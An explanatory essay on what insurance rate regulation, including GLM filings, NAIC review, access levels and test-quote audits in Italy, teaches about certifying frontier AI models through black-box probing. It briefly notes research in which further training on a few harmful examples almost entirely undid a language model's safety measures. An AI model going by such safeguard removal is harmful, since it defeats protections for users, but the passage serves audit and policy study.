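# What insurance rate regulation teaches about certifying learned models through black-box probing

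## Insurance rate regulation and the kinds of access an examiner can have

US states regulate the prices insurers charge, especially for car and home insurance. Insurers set most of these prices with statistical models that learn from past claims. In most states, they must send the state insurance department a rate filing, the documents that justify the prices. State officials have therefore spent years deciding whether particular learned models are acceptable for use on the public. Under current proposals for AI oversight, outside examiners would make similar decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

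Insurance regulators mostly review rates by reading the pricing formula, the description of the data and the insurer's reasons. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups do most of the black-box probing, in which they enter invented customers into a company's model and check the prices that come back. By contrast, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that outside audits of the leading AI systems had until then relied mainly on sending inputs and looking at outputs.

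### How a premium is built

An insurer has to name a price before it knows what the product will cost, so the price starts from an estimate. Suppose the owners of 10,000 ordinary cars make claims of $3.5 million in a year. That is $350 per car, a figure actuaries call the pure premium. If expenses and profit take 30 percent of every premium, the insurer needs to charge 350 / 0.70 = $500. (In practice the actuary first adjusts the old claims for rising repair costs, for cases still unsettled and for the odd catastrophe.)

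The $500 is the base rate, the price for a reference customer. Everyone else pays the base rate multiplied by rating factors, one for each characteristic that changes the price. A driver with a recent accident might carry a factor of 1.4, and a car that is cheap to repair a factor of 0.9. Someone with both pays

500 × 1.4 × 0.9 = $630.

The rules and tables behind this sum make up the insurer's rating plan.

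The factors come from claims records. The *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), a manual from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, gives an example in which one group of vehicles has a factor of 0.90. The insurer paid out 63 percent of that group's premiums in claims, against 70 percent for the reference group, so these owners are overpaying even with their discount. The indicated new factor is 0.90 × 63/70 = 0.81. A rating factor thus estimates a group's cost relative to the reference group's, and anyone who has the claims data can check it.

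Setting factors one at a time has a flaw, which is double counting. If young drivers tend to own cars that are expensive to repair, the same crashes push up both the factor for youth and the factor for the car. Insurers get around this with a generalized linear model (GLM), which estimates all the factors together. GLMs made up the majority of predictive models in personal car and home rating plans according to NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper for state reviewers. A GLM has these parts:

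- The target variable, Y, is the quantity to predict, such as the yearly claims cost of one car. The modeler assumes that it follows a probability distribution from a standard family.
- The linear predictor, η = Xβ, is a weighted sum. X holds the customer's characteristics and β holds the coefficients, which the fitting procedure estimates from the data.
- The link function, g, connects that sum to the expected value of the target: E(Y) = μ = g⁻¹(η).

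Pricing models commonly use the logarithm as the link, because it turns a sum of coefficients into a product of factors. In the example above, the reference car contributes ln 350 = 5.858, the accident adds 0.336, which is the logarithm of its table entry 1.4, and the cheap repairs subtract 0.105. The total is 6.089, and e raised to that power is about 441, the expected claims cost in dollars. Dividing by 0.70 for expenses and profit gives $630 again.

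The table can look more reliable than it is. NAIC cautions that a GLM treats its data as fully credible, however little there is. Without the standard errors, a reviewer cannot distinguish a factor estimated from forty drivers from one estimated from forty thousand. The insurer may also choose a factor that differs from the fitted one, so a filed rating plan can reflect the insurer's judgment as well as the model's estimates.

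### What the law asks of a rate

State rating laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Where a statute doesn't define these terms, the NAIC handbook gives their usual meanings.

A rate is excessive if it is higher than the insurer needs for an acceptable profit, though in some states no rate counts as excessive while the market is competitive. A rate is inadequate if charging it for long would threaten the insurer's solvency. The test for inadequacy exists because an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims later.

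Every rating plan discriminates in the plain sense, because it charges people different prices. A plan is "unfairly discriminatory" when differences in expected cost cannot reasonably explain the differences in price. A state may also forbid the use of a characteristic. A few states restrict the use of gender or marital status in car insurance, so an insurer there can break the law even if it has accurate statistics on how men and women drive.

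The standard applies to the estimate, so heavier claims than expected do not prove that a rate was inadequate. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in this field, stated in a 1988 principle that a rate passes all three tests if it is a sound actuarial estimate of everything the insurer can expect to pay for taking on the risk. An examiner therefore cannot establish that a rate is lawful from a list of prices alone, however long, and must also look at the costs.

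### Who must act before a rate takes effect

States agree on the standard far more than on when anyone has to apply it.

| Type of filing law | What the insurer must do | What the regulator must do | When the rate takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | File the rate and wait | Approve or refuse it, often by a deadline | After approval |
| File-and-use | File by the day it starts using the rate, or a set time before | Nothing, but it may disapprove the rate later | On filing, or after the waiting period |
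| Use-and-file | File within a set time after starting to use the rate | Nothing in advance | When the insurer chooses |
| Open competition | Keep its records and produce them on request | Nothing in advance | When the insurer chooses |

NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025) lists the rule in each state. California requires prior approval for private car insurance. Texas has file-and-use for most lines, Arizona lets insurers file up to 30 days after they start using a rate, and Wyoming requires no filing in competitive markets. Many states mix the systems. Kentucky lets insurers in a competitive market use a rate and file it within 15 days, but requires prior approval for changes that would move any policy's premium by more than 25 percent in a year. Florida lets car insurers file before or after using a rate, but a company that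 files afterwards must return the excess if the rate proves excessive.

Illinois was long the only state with no rating law, and the NAIC handbook still lists it that way. *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes* (Hancock, 2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed bills that let the state's insurance department review and approve changes to home and car rates. *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes* (Amacher, 2026) describes a power to object to rates the department deems excessive. That power sounds closer to later disapproval than to prior approval, which would require an insurer to wait before changing its rates.

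Many prior approval laws contain a deemer provision, under which a rate counts as approved if the department has not refused it within a certain number of days (30 in Maryland, 60 in California). A rate can therefore be approved without any finding that the model is sound.

### The association behind the manuals

Much of the written guidance on reviewing insurance models comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes it as a private, tax-exempt organization whose members are the insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. The NAIC has no regulatory authority over insurers. It drafts "model laws", which are templates for legislation that bind nobody until a state's legislature enacts them and the governor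 signs them. Its white paper on predictive models does not change any state's legal standards.

Many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own, so since 2019 states have been able to ask NAIC staff to review pricing models free of charge. According to a draft manual from NAIC (2025), the staff write a confidential technical report for regulators. They do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any variable in it, and they do not separately analyze whether a variable correlates with an unlawful characteristic. Staff time is also limited, and the draft would allow each state two initial reviews a month and generally restrict reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and outside vendors active in ten or more states. The state still makes the legal judgment, even if nobody on its staff could have written the report.

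### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

What an examiner can find out depends on what they are allowed to access. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from work on security and software testing, and added two of their own, outside-the-box access and "de facto white-box" access.

An examiner with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Test quotes, the prices an insurer offers to invented or sample customers, give an examiner this kind of access to the insurer's rating plan.

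White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's internals and run experiments on them. For a neural network, the type of model behind today's AI systems, the internals include the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input). White-box access also lets the examiner train the model further and observe what changes. Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box. One of them, de facto white-box access, lets an examiner run any experiment on the internals but not copy the weights, which partly addresses developers' fear of theft.

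Outside-the-box access is access to a model's training data, code, documents and internal test results, and to the staff who built it.

Outside-the-box access cannot be ranked with the other kinds from least to most, because an examiner can have plenty of it without any access to the model, or full access to the model without any of it. Casper and colleagues tabulate which techniques each form of access permits, and the records alone do not let an examiner query the model even once. Full white-box access also does not reveal what data the developer trained on.

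A filed GLM is at the white-box end of the range, and this requires little disclosure because the model's internals are just its table of factors. In a plan with ten characteristics and ten levels for each, a hundred multipliers and a base rate determine the premium for ten billion combinations. A reviewer with a calculator can work out any of these premiums without asking the insurer for a quote. The parts of the filing that describe the data and give the insurer's reasons provide outside-the-box access, and how much they provide depends on what the state asks for.

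White-box access is much weaker when the model is a neural network. In a rating plan without interactions between factors, a factor of 1.4 for a recent accident raises the price by 40 percent for everyone it applies to. No single weight in a large network can be interpreted on its own like that. An examiner may have every number in the model and still be unable to predict its next output without running it. Insurance is moving in this direction too, since insurers also build models from decision trees and neural networks, and NAIC calls GLMs only "relatively transparent" by comparison. Regulators' apparent comfort with white-box review comes partly from the access and partly from the simplicity of the models they review.

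### What a certificate would claim

Certification is a formal finding by a legally authorised body that a model meets a stated standard. It goes further than an audit, which can list problems without deciding whether the model meets the standard. People who never saw the evidence will rely on a certificate. A department's prior-approval decision comes close to certification if it follows real review, but a rate does not if it takes effect by default under a deemer provision or without review under file-and-use.

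A premium formula is relatively easy to certify because the customer answers a fixed list of questions, and the permitted answers are known in advance. A frontier model accepts whatever people type, and often images and files too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^500 possible inputs that are just 100 pieces long, so nobody will test them all or find a table that represents them.

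The outputs differ as much. A rating plan returns a dollar amount, and the same answers always produce the same amount. A frontier model returns text or code, or acts through other software, and its developer usually has it choose partly at random among likely continuations. Two identical requests can therefore get different replies, and someone has to judge whether each is acceptable.

That judgment needs a standard. Insurance has a long-established one based on something measurable, since each year's claims show roughly what each group of customers cost. AI audits have no common standard like this. Casper and colleagues point out that what an audit tests for depends on the system, its use and the risks it poses. Some of the harms that people most want to exclude are also rare or have never happened, so auditors have no equivalent of a claims record to compare against.

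A model may also change after it is examined. A GLM's factors change only when the insurer changes them, although reviewers still have to ask how often the company updates the model and the customer data that feeds it. A frontier model reaches the public as part of a larger system, with standing instructions, input and output filters, and connections to other software, and the developer can change any of these without touching the weights. The weights are also easy to alter. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A certificate for such a system would have to specify the weights and everything around them that the examiner tested, and would need a rule for which later changes are small enough to ignore.

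## Rate filings: what insurers disclose about learned pricing models

Most insurers send their filings through SERFF, an electronic system for submitting rates, rules and policy forms to state regulators. When the prices are based on a learned model, the filing typically includes the rating factors, a description of the claims data, statistics on how well the model predicts, and a memorandum justifying the insurer's choices. Some departments have insurers file the model separately from the rates that depend on it. Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, for example, tells insurers to file a new or changed model under its own filing type.

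The insurer writes all of this material, so what a regulator learns from it depends on which questions the department asks and how thoroughly anyone checks the answers.

### From submission to decision

In its white paper on predictive models, the NAIC advises state reviewers to find out whether each input relates to expected cost, how the insurer built the model and cleaned its data, and how the model changes the rating plan. Reviewers are also supposed to work fast enough that insurers can get products to market. When a reviewer finds a gap or a possible breach of the law, the department sends the insurer an objection, a written question or complaint. The insurer answers or changes the filing, and this can repeat several times before the department decides.

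A state that wants technical help can bring in NAIC's model review staff. A draft of the staff's manual, which NAIC circulated in June 2025, sets out the steps:

1. The state's reviewer checks a confidential database to see whether another state or NAIC has already reviewed the model.
2. If not, the reviewer collects the supporting documents from the insurer and sends a request. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a date.
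3. The staff write their report, and the state decides what to put to the insurer.
4. When the insurer's answers come back, the staff look for high-priority and medium-priority questions that are still open.
5. The state arranges a call with the insurer about those questions, and then makes its own legal decision.

The NAIC task force responsible for the manual adopted a revised version on November 4, 2025. The minutes, NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), also describe a problem that objections are meant to catch. Michael McKenney of the Pennsylvania Insurance Department complained that insurers were creating a risk class called "unknown" for customers whose data an outside vendor could not supply. Sometimes this happened because the vendor's system was down when the insurer sent its query, a name was misspelled, or one character was wrong in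 a 17-digit string. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45 percent of the policies, and the insurer still wanted to use the score in pricing.

Another insurer proposed a rate for customers in an "unknown" territory that was more than 1,000 percent above the rate for known territory. Pennsylvania regulators approved the filing only after they had raised the issue three times and the company had removed the rate.

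Even a factor of 1.00 for "unknown" can be a hidden surcharge. Suppose a vendor returns scores for half of an insurer's customers, and their new factors average 0.90, while the other half get 1.00. The average factor is 0.95, so the insurer has to multiply its base rate by 1/0.95 to collect the same total, and the unscored customers pay about 5.3 percent more. Pennsylvania's remedy is to give unscored customers the scored customers' average factor, here 0.90. The base rate is then multiplied by 1/0.90, and an unscored customer pays 0.90/0.90 = 1 times the old premium.

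Test quotes would probably not have revealed this, because the "unknown" class applies to people for whom a lookup has failed, and someone inventing a customer types in a valid address and a correctly spelled name. A reviewer can find it by reading the table. The officials at the meeting did not agree on a common rule. Missouri's representative thought each state should set its own policy, and an insurance trade association warned against writing rules around extreme cases.

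### Four levels of information

NAIC's white paper lists many things a reviewer may want to know about a GLM and sorts them into four levels by when the reviewer is likely to need them. Insurers have to provide an item only if a state requires it. NAIC estimates that insurers already have more than half of this information in their internal documents, and that about a quarter would take real analysis to produce.

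| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | Sources of all data; significance tests for each variable; differences between the fitted factors and the ones the insurer chose |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | All the coefficients; tests of stability over time; premium changes for existing customers |
| 3 | When levels 1 and 2 leave a concern unresolved | A rational explanation for each variable; correlations between variables; a premium calculator |
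| 4 | When a serious concern remains after level 3 | Variables the insurer tested and rejected; sample records with the model's output; access to the people who built the model |

The review starts with the data sources because their quality limits the quality of the model. For data from outside the company, the NAIC asks the reviewer to find out how the insurer checked that the data are accurate, complete and free of obvious correlation with protected classes, such as race. The reviewer also asks how the insurer divided its data between fitting the model and testing it, and whether anyone looked at the test data too early, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

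At level 2, the insurer supplies every coefficient needed to calculate the model's output "for any real or hypothetical set of inputs". This is the most powerful item on the list because it gives the regulator the white-box access described earlier. That access is incomplete when one of the inputs is itself a score. NAIC notes that a regulator may see the output of a credit or driving-behavior model without having the data that went into it.

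Level 4 includes much of what an examiner would need to catch a careless or dishonest insurer, such as a comparison of the claims data with outside reports. It also includes the data before and after cleaning, but NAIC says most regulators may never ask for this data and do not plan to rebuild any models. So a reviewer can learn from a filing what the formula computes, but generally takes the insurer's word that the formula came from the data described.

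### Why reviewers ask for a reason

The usual evidence that a variable belongs in a model is its p-value, the probability that a variable with no real effect would show a pattern at least this strong by luck. NAIC suggests questioning any p-value above 5 percent. A low p-value is much weaker evidence if the insurer tested a thousand variables and kept the best than if it tested only one.

The white paper uses almost exactly this example, with a winning p-value of 0.001. If 1,000 variables have nothing to do with claims, each has a 0.1 percent chance of scoring that well. Treating the tests as independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

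1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent.

An insurer that buys a large consumer database can therefore expect to find impressive results in pure noise. This is called data dredging. It can't be detected from the final table of coefficients, so the reviewer has to know how many variables the insurer tried. The full list of rejected variables is a level 4 item, so a reviewer would normally request it only after developing serious concerns. But the insurer may already have disclosed the number of variables it tried in its level 1 account of how it selected them.

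The other defence is the rational explanation, in which the insurer says why a higher value of each variable should mean more claims, or fewer. NAIC wants more than a demonstration of correlation, though it considers proof of causation neither practical nor expected. If the insurer has no explanation, the reviewer should examine the variable more closely. In the white paper, the explanation is a level 3 item for GLMs, but the 2025 draft checklists list it as essential information that NAIC staff want before they write a full initial report.

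The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, objected to the requirement in comments that NAIC published with the minutes. It argued that companies select variables because they correlate with losses, and that asking for a rational explanation could bring subjective bias into an analytical process because people can interpret such explanations differently.

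NAMIC has a point, since people can invent an explanation for almost anything, and a true predictor may have a cause that nobody has worked out. But without an explanation, the reviewer would have to rely entirely on statistical tests, which a useless variable can pass by luck. An explanation at least gives the reviewer something to challenge. It works best as a reason to ask for more evidence, and its plausibility alone should not count as evidence.

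### Existing customers and the Allstate filing

A new model changes current customers' prices. At level 2, NAIC asks for a dislocation analysis, in which the insurer reprices these customers under the new plan and reports how many would see each size of increase or decrease. The reviewer should learn the largest changes and be able to explain them to the people affected.

Insurers often phase in large premium changes. The NAIC cautions that some ways of softening these changes can weaken the link between premium and expected cost, and some states may view the result as unfairly discriminatory. If two drivers cost the same to insure but one pays more because of what the company charged last year, the difference in their premiums doesn't reflect risk.

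The concern is greater with price optimization, in which an insurer sets prices partly by how customers are likely to respond to them. A company might raise premiums most for the people least likely to leave. At the November 2025 meeting, McKenney cited the principle, from an earlier NAIC white paper on the practice, that customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same coverage. The NAIC draft checklists include questions about what the model optimizes and whether it uses anything other than differences in the cost of claims.

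In the best-known example, Allstate told Maryland's regulators in 2013 that nearly all of its roughly 93,000 car insurance customers there were paying outdated premiums. It proposed to move them toward the new rates using what it called a retention model. The regulators questioned the company and then rejected the plan as discriminatory.

Years later, *Suckers List* (Varner and Sankin, 2020), an investigation by The Markup and Consumer Reports, analyzed the customer-level figures in that filing and found that the complicated model produced a simple pattern. Customers due a decrease would have received no more than about half a percent off. Among customers due an increase, those already paying the highest premiums would have faced rises of up to 20 percent, and the others at most about 5 percent. One man was paying more than $7,500 for six months. Allstate's own risk model put the right price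 at $3,750, but a cut of half a percent on $7,500 is less than $40.

Allstate said the model was meant to spare customers abrupt premium changes, and the filing does not prove what the model's designers intended. It does show what the plan would have done, because it gave each customer's current premium, the premium the risk model supported and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. An outsider could not have reconstructed this by requesting quotes for invented new customers, who have no existing premium for the retention model to adjust.

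### Random forests and gradient boosting

The model so far has been a GLM, but many newer models use decision trees. A decision tree sorts customers into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is under 25 and whether the car is more than ten years old, and predicts a cost for each group. A random forest builds many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. A gradient boosting machine builds small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

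A tree-based model has no single number like the 1.4 for a recent accident, because the effect of an accident can depend on the driver's age, the car and every other variable the trees use. NAIC (2021) reported that its staff were already reviewing random forests and other non-GLM models without written guidance from the task force. Guidance for tree-based models followed in the summer of 2022 (NAIC 2024).

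That guidance, NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), keeps the four levels but changes what goes into them:

- **Settings.** At level 1, the reviewer now asks for the choices that controlled the fitting: how many trees, how many questions deep, how much data each endpoint must contain, and how far each new tree in a boosting machine may shift the prediction. NAIC regards a depth of eight or more as extremely high, and describes tree models as notorious for overfitting, which means learning the accidents of past data.
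- **Reasons and plots.** The rational explanation moves up from level 3 to level 1. The insurer also has to supply a plot of how the prediction changes with each variable, and a ranking of how much each variable contributes.
- **Sample records.** Five to ten worked examples move up from level 4 to level 2. The insurer must show how to get from the customer's characteristics to the model's prediction using the documents in the filing.
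- **Complete documentation.** A new level 1 item asks for enough detail to reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer. The insurer can file every tree as a diagram, write the trees out as if-then rules, or provide a table of every possible combination of characteristics.

To draw a partial dependence plot for age, the modeler takes a set of customers, changes everyone's age to 20, runs the model and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. The method treats age as independent of the other variables, so the average can include customers who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The plot can also hide opposite effects, because it is flat if a variable raises the prediction for half the customers and lowers it equally for the rest.

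A partial dependence plot summarizes black-box queries that the insurer has run on its own model. A reviewer can read a variable's effect from the formula of a GLM, but with a random forest depends much more on experiments that the insurer chose and averaged. Full documentation partly reduces this dependence, because a reviewer who can reproduce the model can run different experiments.

Even full documentation may not be useful to a person reading it. A tree eight questions deep has up to 2⁸ = 256 endpoints, so a thousand such trees can have 256,000. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), in comments published by the NAIC, conceded that a company could show every tree but doubted that this would add any insight. It also called the table of all combinations infeasible, and this is true even for the ten-characteristic plan described earlier.

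NAIC asks for less in its June 2025 draft checklists. It lists a diagram of only the first tree in each model as essential, and moves the complete documentation into a category of information that reviewers sometimes need. The first tree is a poor sample of a boosting machine because all the later trees are built to correct it. A state that accepts the shorter version gives up the ability to calculate any customer's price from the filing, which was the main strength of reviewing GLMs.

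The same draft has a checklist for neural networks, which insurers used mostly to produce scores from images in 2021. The checklist asks for a table comparing the classes the network predicted with the true ones. APCIA objected that neural networks do much more than classify. It added that their "factors" may mean even less to regulators than those of decision trees.

### How much reviewing anyone can do

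NAIC's staff cannot review everything, so they cap each state's monthly requests and focus on large insurers and vendors, as described earlier. NAIC's draft allows exceptions for a new product or for a smaller company with an innovative method. States that have made fewer requests in the past six months get priority.

Some states must respond to a filing within a fixed period, often 30 days, which makes the queue harder to manage. The draft reserves at least four places a month for these states. It also reserves two more places for each new review, because the staff expect to have to check the insurer's answers, and it aims to finish those checks within 30 days of receiving them. One round of answers could therefore take up a state's entire 30-day period, unless its law pauses the deadline while the insurer replies.

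Insurers criticized the limits on several grounds. In its comments to NAIC, APCIA argued that a company's size is a poor guide to risk, because large companies can hire skilled modelers while a small one may be using a model it barely understands. It suggested looking at complaint rates or the quality of a company's internal controls. NAMIC reported that its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than the states' own, and urged state insurance departments to rebuild their staff.

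The technical review also omits disparate impact, one of the most disputed questions about learned prices. Disparate impact is a heavier burden on a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, and NAIC staff do not test for it. NAIC's white paper lists disparate impact and proxies for protected classes among the important topics outside its scope. The draft GLM checklist treats the list of rejected variables and an insurer's account of the steps it took to meet a state's rules on unfair discrimination as information that reviewers sometimes need. A state that relies on the standard package may have a thorough report on how well the model predicts but very little information about whom it harms.

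### Trade secrets

A detailed filing could reveal an insurer's pricing model, which is valuable to competitors, so confidentiality is a high priority for NAMIC's members. In its comments to NAIC, NAMIC wanted the manual to list each participating state's legal authority to share documents, and it asked how NAIC would control access to the database. It also proposed contract language that would make insurers intended beneficiaries of the confidentiality terms.

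State law provides the first protection for confidential material. Each state decides which parts of a filing are confidential and how the public can request the rest, and the NAIC warns insurers that a filing may become part of the public record. When NAIC staff help a state review a filing, that state's confidentiality rules still apply.

Under its contract with the state, NAIC also may use the documents only to support the review and may share them only with the state's permission. If someone subpoenas them, NAIC must notify the state, use its best efforts to resist, and let the insurer intervene in court, although NAIC may comply with a court order. NAIC does not publish which states have signed the contract.

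These rules answer much of the objection to disclosure, because they let an examiner see a secret formula without giving it to competitors. They don't help a state whose own statutes are weak, as NAMIC pointed out after praising Maine's. Under the rules, the insurer also does not routinely receive the report, so it may repeat the same mistake in another state. Allstate was among the companies that asked for copies. Policyholders and researchers cannot check the review at all. Outsiders could analyze Allstate's Maryland plan only because they could obtain the filing.

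### Can a language model review a filing?

Rate filings can run to thousands of pages. *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026), by two members of NAIC's model review team, tests whether AI could do some of the reading. They made up a filing for the test, so they knew what was wrong with it and could upload it without exposing anyone's trade secrets.

They began with a table of a million imaginary policies. Twelve variables, including the driver's age and prior claims, had real effects. For each policy they multiplied $500 by the assumed factors and drew a random claims cost around that figure, so that most policies had no claims and a few had large ones. Then they added 100 nonsense variables. Each was randomly set to "yes" for about 5 percent of policies and "no" for the rest, and they changed 30 percent of the entries to "missing".

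From those 100 they kept the three with the lowest p-values and named them as the recent purchase of a Fender guitar, the purchase of an actuarial seminar, and the purchase of Coldplay tickets. The filing included a rational explanation for each, such as that guitarists have good taste and so avoid distasteful activities like car accidents.

In the final model, the guitar variable failed the statistical tests. The seminar and Coldplay variables passed them despite being noise, and were rejected only because their explanations made no sense. This small example shows why reviewers ask for explanations, and that requiring one achieves little unless someone judges whether it is any good.

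The 40-page filing had 30 issues in all. Some were typing errors, such as naming the identity link where the insurer had used the logarithm. Others went deeper:

- The filing did not disclose how many variables the insurer had tried.
- It compared predictions with actual claims on the data used to fit the model.
- It charged customers with missing data as if they had all bought Coldplay tickets.
- The expert who certified the model was one Dug Waffles Kloese, apparently a dog, whose qualification was having worked closely with an actuary for three years.

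Perez and Kloese wrote a prompt based on the NAIC's GLM checklist and gave it to four AI tools. They scored the answers, noted which issues the tools had missed, added and reworded questions, and ran the test again.

| Tool | Issues found, first prompt | Issues found, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Opus 4.5) | 4 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek (v3.2) | 14 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Gemini (3 Flash, through NotebookLM) | 5 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
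| GPT (GPT-5, then GPT-5.2) | 2 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Even the best score is under half. The gains are also hard to interpret, because the second prompt was written with knowledge of what the tools had missed in this filing, which a reviewer facing a real filing would not have. The GPT version also changed between rounds, so it is unclear how much of GPT's jump from 2 to 14 came from the prompt.

DeepSeek did worse in the second round. It did not mention "pure p-value fishing", the central problem with the nonsense variables, which it had identified in the first. More specific questions may have led it to miss problems that no question covered, though one run of each prompt is not enough to be sure. After the second round, several tools still missed the contradictory figures for how the insurer had split its data and the lack of validation on the test data.

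Perez and Kloese concluded that generative AI probably should not review a pricing GLM but can certainly assist. They argued that no list of questions could cover every possible issue, and that the tools can invent problems and give different answers to the same request. They recommended using the tools to summarize filings, extract tables and write code. The share of their audience who saw no benefit in an AI check of their own filings rose from 3 of 68 before the talk to 12 of 62 after it.

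Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Perez and Kloese listed scoring new versions as possible future research. Giving the same filing to human reviewers would also help, since their slides include no human score and nobody knows how many of the 30 issues a busy state insurance department would catch.

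## Test quotes: what querying a price reveals

Someone who can't see an insurer's filing can still request test quotes with just a web browser and a made-up driver profile, at almost no cost.

### Matched pairs

The basic method is the matched pair. A tester requests a quote for a 32-year-old born in Milan, with a particular car, address and driving record, then requests another for a driver who is identical except for being born in Naples. If the second price is €50 higher, birthplace caused the difference, unless the price changed for a reason unrelated to the form. This happens because insurers revise their prices and websites run experiments on their visitors. Careful testers therefore also submit control pairs, which are two requests with the same profile, to measure how much the price changes for such reasons.

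One pair of quotes covers only one kind of driver. A surcharge for birthplace might apply only to young drivers, so researchers repeat the comparison across many combinations of age, car, address and driving record.

Journalists have requested test quotes under different names. Busca, in *Algorithmic pricing in insurance*, describes a BBC radio test which suggested that people with names common among ethnic minorities may get higher car insurance quotes. Supervisors occasionally request test quotes too. Italy's insurance regulator, IVASS, tried seven driver profiles on six comparison websites in 2014, as Fabris, Mishler and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021).

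A US regulator can ask for something better, a way to calculate the rate charged to a consumer, ideally a premium calculator in a spreadsheet. NAIC lists this among its level 3 items. The reviewer can then change one characteristic slightly and see how much the premium changes, which is called sensitivity testing. NAIC also suggests asking whether the insurer has done this testing itself, and looking for large jumps between neighboring values of a factor.

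A calculator has no random noise or daily limit, and the reviewer can set inputs that no public web form asks for. But the insurer supplies it, and it reproduces the filed rating plan, so only a real quote would reveal that someone had loaded the wrong table into the live system.

### How many quotes recover a tariff

Suppose a rating plan has 12 factors with 10 levels each. That makes 10^12, or a trillion, types of customer, too many to request a quote for each. But suppose the tester knows that the plan only multiplies a base rate by one number for each factor, like the plan behind the $630 premium earlier. Each factor's reference level has a multiplier of 1, which leaves nine unknown multipliers per factor. Including the base rate, the plan has 1 + 12 × 9 = 109 unknowns.

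The tester can find the base rate and the multipliers one at a time. The reference customer's quote of $500 is the base rate. Changing only the accident record gives $700, so the multiplier for an accident is 700/500 = 1.4. After 107 more changes like this, the tester can calculate all trillion premiums, including those for customer profiles nobody has tested.

Now suppose factors can interact. Youth alone multiplies the price by 1.5 and a sports car alone by 1.2, so without an interaction, a young driver with a sports car would pay 500 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $900. If the insurer quotes $1,080, the combination has an extra multiplier of 1.2. Each pair of factors has 9 × 9 = 81 such combinations, and 12 factors form 66 pairs. The tester therefore needs 66 × 81 = 5,346 more quotes, or 5,455 in all.

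If up to m factors can interact, the number of quotes is the sum of C(12, k) × 9^k for k from 0 to m, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 factors. The table converts these numbers into time at about 700 quotes a day, the pace that Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues report in *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) for an Italian comparison website.

| What the tester knows about the formula | Exact quotes needed | Time at 700 a day |
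|---|---|---|
| The factors only multiply | 109 | Under 4 hours |
| Any two factors may interact | 5,455 | 8 days |
| Any three factors may interact | 165,835 | 8 months |
| Any eight factors may interact | 25.6 billion | 100,000 years |
| Nothing | 1 trillion | 3.9 million years |

The row for eight factors corresponds to a boosting machine whose trees are eight questions deep, since each tree can then combine up to eight characteristics. A real model would usually be simpler than this worst case, and a good approximation would take far fewer quotes. The difference from the first row is still enormous, and it is due entirely to what the tester knows before sending the first query.

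The filing is the best place to learn the structure. According to the NAIC, modelers typically leave out interactions unless they are particularly important, and reviewers should focus on why the insurer included the ones it did. If the filing lists three interacting pairs, the tester needs only 109 + 3 × 81 = 352 quotes.

A tester without the filing has to guess the structure, and a wrong guess produces wrong factors. Suppose the insurer multiplies a base rate of $450 by its factors and then adds a flat fee of $50. The reference customer still pays $500, but a driver with an accident pays 450 × 1.4 + 50 = $680, so the tester would calculate a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.4. A tester who suspects a fee can work it out with one extra quote, for a customer who differs from the reference in two characteristics at once. A surcharge on a single rare combination of characteristics is much harder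 to find by guessing.

### Birthplace and gender in Italy

European law forbids insurers from using gender to set premiums. In 2014 IVASS also issued non-binding guidance asking companies operating in Italy to stop using country of birth. Insurers may still collect both and do so on their websites, so a tester can change either answer directly.

Fabris and colleagues wrote the ban as an equation, f(s, x) = f(s′, x). The price f must be the same for any two values of the protected characteristic, s and s′, when everything else about the driver, x, stays the same. A matched pair of quotes tests exactly this. A single price difference clearly larger than the noise shows that the equation doesn't hold, and the tester doesn't need to know claims costs.

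They collected their quotes from a popular comparison website over 17 days in July 2020. For each combination of age, city, car, mileage and claims history, they sent 12 queries in random order, one for each pairing of two genders with six birthplaces. They then repeated the first query as a control, but because of a design flaw, only the last 71 of the 180 combinations had one. The 2,160 profiles produced 19,608 quotes from nine companies. If every company's plan had been purely multiplicative, and the team had known it, 18 profiles would have been enough to recover all the factors they varied.

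Rondina and colleagues ran a larger version in January 2024, with 7,680 queries. The table compares the average of the five cheapest offers for each driver.

| Pair compared | 2020: median difference | 2020: pairs within €5 | 2024: median difference | 2024: pairs within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | 5% | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | 6% | €113 | 4% |
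| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | 9% | – | – |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | 5% | – | – |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | 6% | – | – |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | – | – | €252 | 0% |
| Born in China, not Milan | – | – | €128 | 4% |
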